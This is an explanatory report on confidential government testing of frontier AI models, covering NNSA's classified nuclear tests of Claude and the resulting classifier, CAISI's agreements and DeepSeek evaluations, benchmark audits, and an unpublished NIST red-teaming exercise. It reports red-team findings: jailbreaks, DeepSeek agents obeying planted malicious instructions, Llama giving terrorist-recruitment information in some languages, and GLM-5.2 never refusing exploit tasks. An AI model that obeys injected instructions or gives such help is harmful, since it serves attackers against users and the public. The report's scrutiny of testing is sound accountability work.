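# Confidential government testing of frontier AI models: limits on peer review and public accountability, and proposed disclosure rules

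## Why governments test AI models in confidence, and what outside scrutiny requires

In confidential government testing of artificial intelligence (AI), a state body examines a company's AI model and withholds some or all of its methods, findings or terms of access from the public. This testing mostly covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of it is pre-deployment testing, in which someone other than the developer tests a model before its release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, does most of this work in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does most of it in the United Kingdom. Both look for capabilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

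Officials and companies may rely on the findings of confidential government tests when they decide whether to release a model or tell the public that it is safe enough. Outsiders often have to take these judgments on trust. There are sound reasons for keeping parts of a test secret, but they do not all apply to the same parts, and much of the dispute over government testing is about which facts each reason justifies withholding.

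### What a government tester does

Testers have a few standard methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. A human uplift study measures whether people do better at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as a web search, often by randomly assigning participants to one or the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, distinguishes these methods.

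Testing the version of a model that customers use is a poor way to measure what the model can do. Its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests and has usually added classifiers, which are separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. If a tester asks for help with a toxin and the model declines, the tester learns something about the safeguards but not whether the model could help without them. Because users do find ways around safeguards after release, testers want a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and the ability to turn off the classifiers. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent institute, developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

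Testers also differ in how much access they get to a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets the tester train it further on their own data. White-box access gives full access to the model's internals. The level of access can affect what testers find. A model may give a dangerous answer so rarely that a few hundred prompts never produce it, but a tester who can see the probabilities can tell that the answer is possible.

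Testers also need enough time. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given so little time can often find only the obvious weaknesses.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that government institutes would focus their testing on cyberattack and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In cybersecurity, testers want to know whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, a skill that is also useful to defenders. In chemistry and biology, the worry is that a model could give a would-be attacker knowledge they lack. Knowledge of nuclear weapons is harder to test because many of the correct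 answers are state secrets. The paper expected the institutes to share their results confidentially with partners and probably to publish them too, perhaps with some details redacted.

### Four reasons for secrecy

Officials and researchers most readily justify confidentiality by saying that a published test can help an attacker. An attacker can use questions that separate a dangerous model from a harmless one to work out what to learn and which model to learn it from. Full transcripts are riskier to publish because they may name particular pathogens or show which trick defeated a safeguard. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, an August 2026 news report in Campus Technology, similarly says that a detailed public benchmark of hacking ability would let malicious actors measure and improve their own systems.

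Published questions also leak into training data, because developers train models on text from the internet. A model that has seen the answers will score well whatever its real ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which one OpenAI model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about a well-known public set of programming problems. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of problems from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID number to recite details of the task and its solution.

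Developers have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator with grey-box access can infer parts of a model's architecture from its word probabilities, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues take these risks seriously but think developers can contain them, as companies in other industries do, with on-site reading rooms, expiring accounts and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's own servers.

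The last reason is that testers often depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. Companies often submit to outside tests that no law requires, and Charnock and colleagues list damage to a company's reputation among the risks of letting evaluators in. A developer that dislikes what a tester publishes can offer less access next time, so a tester who wants early access to the next model has some reason to be tactful about the current one. Companies' written policies also give them wide discretion over disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparative assessment of such policies, describes one developer's framework that lets the company decide what any disclosure to government contains and makes no commitment to publish evaluation reports.

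These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. The danger from attackers justifies withholding questions, answers and transcripts. The risk of leakage into training data does too, but only while the test is in use. Trade secrets justify withholding how the developer built the model. Each of these three reasons does little to justify hiding that a test took place or how many questions it had. Results can be sensitive too, but developers regularly publish similar ones in system cards, their reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Embarrassment is the only reason to withhold results simply because they are bad. It is the weakest of the four as a justification to the public, but it may be the hardest to overcome as long as developers can choose whether to give access.

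### Classification, contract and official choice

Secrecy also takes different legal forms, and each has different remedies. Governments restrict classified information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Confidential information here means unclassified information that someone withholds by agreement, under trade-secret law or by official choice. Only the government can declassify a document or clear an outsider to read it. The parties to a contract can renegotiate it, and a legislature can limit what a contract may keep secret. An official who has chosen not to publish information can later decide to publish it.

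In practice, these forms of secrecy mix. Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary US review of new frontier models in June 2026, relies on a classified benchmark and requires nondisclosure protections for the models that companies submit. But Campus Technology reported in August 2026 that the administration had not identified the models likely to fall under the review or explained when testing would begin. A starting date is hard to defend as a military secret, so officials seem to have chosen not to give one.

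A private-sector case whose contract terms are public shows how easily an outsider can assume that a contract required silence when an organisation chose it. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, with money from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement publicly, and that Epoch still needed written consent to share the questions and answers OpenAI had commissioned. But the contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, and many of them did not know. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a forum post claiming that most contributors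 believed only Epoch would use their work. The nondisclosure agreements that contributors had signed covered only the problems.

### Peer review and public accountability

Critics of secret testing tend to ask for two separate things, peer review and public accountability. In peer review, other experts check the science by examining the method, repeating the work where they can, and looking for other explanations of the result. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, but it might equally mean that a safeguard was still active, that the tester prompted badly, or that the answer key was wrong. A high score might mean that the model had already seen the questions.

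To tell these apart a reviewer needs particulars. McCaslin and colleagues ask that a report give, among other things:

- the number of questions, an example, and the method of scoring;
- the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test;
- the techniques the tester used to draw out the model's full ability;
- the number of runs and the uncertainty of the scores;
- how human experts did on the same test, or why no such comparison makes sense;
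- what result would have counted as evidence for or against a dangerous capability.

To repeat a test, a reviewer needs a good report, the same questions, and the same version of the model, which the developer may since have replaced. Where publication would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. This is sensible for a company's own tests, but when the government institute is the tester, someone else has to review the details.

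Public accountability concerns who made a decision, under which rules, and with what consequence. Five Democratic senators raised such issues with the administration on 3 August 2026, according to Campus Technology. They asked how officials would classify a model as a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. The government could answer all of this without releasing any test questions.

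Peer review and public accountability can each exist without the other. Scientists with security clearances could examine a classified test in detail without the public learning what officials did with the result. A government could also publish its rules and every decision it made under them while relying on a test that does not work. Two audits from 2026 suggest that the second possibility deserves more attention than it gets.

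### Two audits of respected benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, which the three models had partly memorised, is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and must write a repair, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI published the final 500 in August 2024.

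In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had re-examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The most common fault was a test so narrow that it rejected correct work. In one case the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair failed if it used a different name.

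OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models failed them, so 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the other 362 were not audited. That is still a lot for a test the whole industry had relied on for a year and a half. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

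Epoch AI had a similar experience with FrontierMath, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the share of problems with errors rose to 42% after human review, and that on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores were higher across the board afterwards, but models ranked in much the same order.

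The two audits needed very different access. Anyone with enough money to hire software engineers could have checked SWE-bench Verified, since its problems and solutions are public. FrontierMath is private apart from 12 problems, so a full check required the hidden questions and their answers. Epoch had all of them, and OpenAI had most. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 problems in the easier tiers, with solutions to 237, and 28 of the 48 hardest problems, with their solutions. An outside mathematician who suspected an error in the private problems could not confirm it.

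Defenders of confidential testing can fairly reply that Epoch found and published its own errors while keeping the questions private. They can add that SWE-bench Verified stayed flawed for 18 months in public, so publishing a test does not guarantee that anyone checks it. Private questions also let Epoch compare GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on problems that OpenAI could see with its scores on problems that Epoch had held back. Epoch found no statistically significant difference, and so no sign that the funder's access had inflated the result. But only Epoch could run that comparison, and the public knows of it because Epoch chose to report it.

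More troublingly, the errors tend to understate what models can do. Most of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified caused correct answers to fail, and FrontierMath scores rose after the correction, which suggests that its errors had also lowered scores. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that its expert auditors found flaws in all six physics benchmarks they examined, and that these flaws made published scores substantially understate what models could do. In mathematics, such errors slightly reduce a developer's prestige. In a test for weapons knowledge, the same kind of mistake would make a dangerous model look safe. Government tests may be better made than the public benchmarks, but fewer people see them, and outsiders can't tell whether their error rates are similar.

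### Six questions

Anyone judging a government testing programme can put six questions to it:

1. Can the public learn that a test took place?
2. Can it learn the rules, such as which models qualify and who decides?
3. Can it learn the method?
4. Can it learn the result?
5. Can it learn what followed, for instance whether the developer delayed or changed the model?
6. Did anyone independent check the test?

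Answers will often be partial. A government may announce a test but withhold the result, or publish a summary that does not let experts judge the method. "Independent" describes someone who neither built the model nor made or ran the test. Even the unusually candid audits of SWE-bench Verified by OpenAI and FrontierMath by Epoch AI do not meet this standard, because each organization had created the test it audited.

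## Classified nuclear-weapons tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began secretly testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Few subjects have stronger legal grounds for secrecy than nuclear weapons, but the work led to a safeguard with published figures. The safeguard, announced in August 2025, is a filter that Anthropic runs on Claude conversations to catch people seeking help with a nuclear weapon.

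### The tests and their missing results

Anthropic disclosed the tests in November 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April to see whether people could misuse it to develop a weapon. A pilot programme running to February 2025 extended the work to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in a top secret environment before. It withheld the findings, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

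Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. In it, the company says that it does not evaluate these risks itself or publish the results of NNSA's evaluations, and that NNSA gives it "only high-level metrics and guidance". The company also dates the partnership to February 2024, two months earlier than Axios reported. The dates may differ because the agreement came before the first tests.

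Anthropic relies on tests whose details it has not seen. This matters because the card's threshold for stronger safeguards covers nuclear as well as biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

The same card gives enough detail on biology for a reader to follow Anthropic's reasoning. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. By Anthropic's analysis, a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic thought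 it too close to rule out the danger and released it with the stronger safeguards. A sceptic can object to the small groups or to Anthropic's thresholds, but can't examine the nuclear tests in the same way because the card gives no score, threshold or number of testers for them.

### Why the law treats nuclear information differently

Unlike most American secrets, nuclear-weapons information can be secret without an official deciding to classify it, and even if the government does not own or control it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

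Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The government interprets this to mean that a physicist who works out a detail of bomb design at home has produced Restricted Data. In 1979 it acted on that interpretation and got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The journalist Howard Morland had written the article from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other people published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether the doctrine is compatible with free speech.

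The same reading could cover a language model's output. If Claude combined facts from public text into a correct detail of weapon design, its answer could be Restricted Data even though nobody had given Claude a secret. An NNSA expert who marked the answer correct would add to the problem by confirming it. Anthropic therefore cannot publish a transcript containing such an answer, and only employees with the right clearance and a need to know can read it.

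The law is a poor reason for withholding which versions of Claude NNSA tested, or whether their safeguards were on. It is harder to tell whether the law prevents publication of the "high-level metrics". NNSA has already prepared a version of its results that it is willing to give a private company. If Anthropic employees without clearances can read that version, it contains no Restricted Data, and someone chose to withhold it from the public. If only cleared employees can read it, the law may prevent its release. Anthropic does not say which is the case.

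### How secret tests produced a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began work on a safeguard. Anthropic's technical account, *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, describes a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and benign. NNSA could not share classified material with Anthropic, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with NNSA. They worked around this in five steps.

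1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to compile a list of indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated synthetic ones from them, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts their number at more than 300.
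4. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the classifier's scores against the label that each prompt should have had.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

The synthetic prompts let NNSA's experts check the classifier without showing Anthropic a classified question or reading a real user's conversation. Anthropic says that overcoming the differences between a security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work.

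By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It soon made mistakes that had not appeared in tests with synthetic prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about these events. A second system, which reviews and summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

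### What the published figures can show

Anthropic reports that in preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and that 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported that the classifier labeled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign.

Anthropic does not give the mix of harmful and benign prompts, but readers can calculate it from these figures. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, and errors made up 3.8% of all labels. Since the classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts, those prompts must have made up 3.8/5.2, or about 73%, of the test set. For a set of 300, that means about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 benign ones.

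Eighty benign prompts are too few to support much confidence in "zero false positives". A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45% of the time. Even a 1% rate matters because people who ask Claude about nuclear physics are rarely trying to build a bomb. Suppose that a million conversations on nuclear subjects include 100 harmful ones. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Anthropic acknowledges false alarms in live use, but does not report the number of false or true alarms.

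The test may also not have been fully separate from the training. Axios reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Anthropic's account describes repeated rounds of refinement but doesn't mention holding back any prompts for a final test. If the published figures come from prompts already used to train or refine the classifier, they are probably too high. Prompts generated from the same few examples may also resemble one another, so 300 of them may test less than 300 independent questions would.

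The biggest gap is that outsiders do not have the criteria. The 94.8% detection rate measures how often the classifier agreed with labels that Anthropic and NNSA had settled between them. If the indicators leave out some route to a weapon, the test prompts probably leave it out too, and the score stays high. An expert reviewer would want to read the indicators, a sample of the prompts and above all the misses. The detection rate would be the same whether the eleven misses were borderline questions about reactor fuel, which would be of little concern, or requests for help with the hardest step in making a bomb, which would be alarming.

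The figures also measure how well the classifier works, not what Claude can do. NNSA set out to learn whether Claude could help someone make a weapon, and the classifier could work well whether or not it can.

### The critics' case and the reply

In October 2025, WIRED reported experts' doubts about the project. One expert, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, argued that the tests might reveal little about NNSA's methods. If Claude had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material, it might perform poorly only because it lacked that knowledge, which would not prove that NNSA's prompts had been thorough.

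The objection assumes that Claude performed poorly, which neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published. If it did, the reason hardly matters for that model, since a model that cannot help is safe whether it lacks the facts or the skill. The objection is much stronger for the next model. A later Claude might work out something the earlier one had never read, and weak prompts that failed to reveal a danger in the earlier model could fail again with the later one.

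Some readers of Anthropic's reports accept the reasons for secrecy but still resent it. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of a later system card, thezvi praised the card's 150 pages but complained that in several places Anthropic mentioned a test, claimed to have learned a lot from it and withheld the results. thezvi made the same complaint, more strongly, about Google's much shorter report on Gemini 3 Pro.

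Defenders of the project can point to the classifier, a usable safeguard that came out of the secret work. Building it took both NNSA's knowledge of which questions worry a weapons specialist and Anthropic's ability to put a filter on its own commercial chatbot. Anthropic also offered to share the approach with its competitors. The classifier is strong evidence that classified testing can be useful, but weaker evidence that the testing was sound, because a helpful list of indicators could come from a thorough examination of Claude or a patchy one.

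Outsiders could also do more to check the classifier's false alarms, since judging those, unlike judging its misses, takes no secret knowledge. Nuclear engineers, doctors, historians and students could write thousands of innocent questions, and Anthropic could publish the share that the classifier flagged. That would replace the 80 or so benign prompts with a serious test without disclosing anything about weapons.

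### Other developers and later models

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, and it was not limited to Anthropic's models. Yet almost all the public evidence of NNSA testing concerns Claude. In August 2025 Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a blueprint for other developers who wanted to work with NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. This does not show that any other developer adopted it, or that NNSA has examined another developer's model. The public learned of the Claude tests from Anthropic about seven months after they began, so the lack of similar announcements is weak evidence that no other tests took place.

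It is unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, after a dispute over military uses of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson told her that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. By October 2026, relations had improved enough for Anthropic's *Partnerships* page to list a $150 million commitment to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme.

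Anthropic's system cards do not show whether nuclear testing of Claude has continued. The contents page of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 instead has a section called "CB evaluations", which covers only chemical and biological risks. Anthropic may have reorganised its reports, or it may no longer have had nuclear tests to report.

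### Answers to the six questions

The public can learn that tests took place, but only for some models and some dates. It cannot learn the rules, such as what result would lead NNSA to object to a release. It knows in outline how the classifier was built and has figures for it, but it knows almost nothing about how Claude was tested and has no results for the model. Anthropic has described the classifier that followed the testing, but has not said whether any of NNSA's findings delayed or changed a release.

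There is also no public sign of an independent check. NNSA ran the tests, wrote the indicators and supplied the example prompts, so when it approved the classifier's labels it was partly approving its own work. The Energy Department is also an Anthropic customer. In 2025 Anthropic announced in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* that about 10,000 people at Livermore, one of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons for NNSA, would get access to Claude. This relationship is a reason to want a second opinion from scientists with security clearances outside the programme, though it is not evidence of bias.

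A modest disclosure rule would improve most of these answers. After each round of tests, NNSA could publish a page listing the model and version, the dates, the number of testers, whether the safeguards were on, whether NNSA asked for changes, and whether the developer made them. NNSA would have to check each page for Restricted Data. Most of these items reveal nothing about how to build a bomb, but NNSA might sometimes have to leave out its requests for changes, since even a general request could hint at what a model got right.

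## The US testing centre and the end of its public reports

CAISI tests American models on a larger scale than NNSA is known to, and it has weaker grounds for secrecy. It is a civilian office, and unlike bomb design, much of what it handles is not secret by law. For most of two years it published test reports detailed enough for outsiders to challenge. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing them, and by November it had a new name and no permanent director. Officials chose most of this secrecy, so they could reverse it.

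### The agreements with developers

CAISI gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements with companies. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. MeriTalk took these partnerships to be the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

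The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do other research with the companies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and had often tested versions with reduced safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing, so some of the work may be unclassified. Microsoft said it would work with government scientists to probe its models for unexpected behaviour and to develop shared datasets and procedures for testing them, according to Insurance Journal.

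The text of the agreements is not public, so outsiders don't know how long CAISI gets with a model, whether it sees more than the model's outputs, or whether a company can delay or block a report. The agreements may allow publication, since the FrontierMath contract allowed more disclosure than outsiders had guessed.

The figure of 40 evaluations is also hard to interpret without a list. It might mean 40 models were tested once each, or a dozen models were tested repeatedly. NIST credited the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but did not name any of the improvements.

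### From American models to Chinese ones

The centre's early reports covered American models. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports soon afterwards. The reports gave scores for tasks in biology, cyberattack and software development, and compared each model with older ones. They are a useful precedent because both companies had submitted their models voluntarily, and the testers could evidently publish results without losing the companies' cooperation.

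Under the Trump administration, CAISI's public reports turned to Chinese models. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study these models and, where appropriate, publish the results. Chinese models are also easier to report on because the leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. CAISI can test them without asking permission and has no access to lose if the developer dislikes the result. It also continued to publish some work on method. For example, NIST described a collaboration with the security company Gray Swan on a public competition to find attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

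### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows what a public government test can offer and how officials can oversell it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. Its main findings were:

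- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more of them.
- One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.
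- When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His claim goes well beyond the findings, which concern one company's models. NIST also wrote in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones, but its cost comparison used only one American model. The fourfold figure for party narratives is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since 1% against 4% would be a much smaller problem than 20% against 80%.

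The jailbreak result matters to a business that builds a product on DeepSeek and wants the model to refuse criminals, but it matters less for a capable criminal, who can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals altogether. CAISI made this point in a later report.

Later reports also let readers see which earlier findings still held. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, found the new DeepSeek model cheaper than the one comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks. Readers could use the government's figures to correct anyone still repeating the 2025 claim about cost.

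### How an outsider can question an eight-month gap

In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI made the bolder claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched models released only two months earlier. Because CAISI published its method and scores, readers can work out where most of the disagreement comes from.

CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted each model's ability into a rating. DeepSeek V4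 was rated 800, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that DeepSeek claimed to match, was rated 999. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point gap triples the odds of success, so Opus 4.6 should solve about three-quarters of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. But the scores behind the ratings are uneven.

| Benchmark | Subject | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
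|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% |
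| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 is level or slightly ahead in science and mathematics. It is far behind on only three of the nine benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, so these three benchmarks carry about half the weight in the assessment. Outsiders cannot get the full question sets for two of them, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the third from a sample of the tasks.

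A critic could object that the eight-month gap therefore depends on tests that nobody else can repeat. CAISI reasonably replies that a model can't have memorised private tests, and that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. The dispute would narrow further if an outside expert could inspect PortBench.

The table also shows that CAISI was still using SWE-bench Verified in May, three months after OpenAI's critical audit of it. Readers who know about the audit can discount that row, but they would not know to discount the results of a secret test that used the same benchmark.

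### The red-teaming report that NIST never released

Problems with publication at NIST began before the orders of 2026. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, under a testing programme called ARIA. WIRED revealed in August 2025 that the results had never been published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises WIRED's findings.

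The researchers tested Meta's Llama model, Synthesia's avatar generator, a modelling platform called Anote and a security product from Robust Intelligence. They found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers also tried out NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use.

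A participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025), a note on a Williams College website, that the group had written a report on the weaknesses it found and that the report was never published. The participant dated the episode to January 2025, the month a new president took office, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, Biden's officials may have made the decision by guessing what their successors would dislike. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under Biden too. One participant suspected that the report's links to diversity policy had prevented its publication. Another theory was that the government was now more concerned with weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department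 declined to comment.

Withholding parts of a report like this can be reasonable, because a list of 139 working attacks would help attackers until the companies had repaired their products. But company representatives attended the exercise, and NIST could have given them time to make repairs and then published a version without the exact prompts. On its own, the number 139 is nearly useless. It comes to three or four findings per researcher, but outsiders don't know how serious they were, how many attempts failed or what the companies fixed. NIST also lost the chance to hear from other experts which parts of its guide didn't work.

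### The deletion in May and the order in June

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Some officials linked his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and presented the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The announcement of those agreements stayed on the Commerce Department's website for less than a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that by 11 May the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The deletion can't have kept the contents secret, because the press had already reported them in detail.

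*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, gave a fuller account. Its unnamed sources said White House officials ordered the deletion while completing an executive order on AI. President Trump signed that order, EO 14409, on 2 June. Within about a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally.

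CAISI still published some reports. On 17 July NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese open-weight model. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and found that GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks in developing software exploits. Later that month CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Officials may have relaxed the halt or exempted Chinese models from it, but they have not published its terms.

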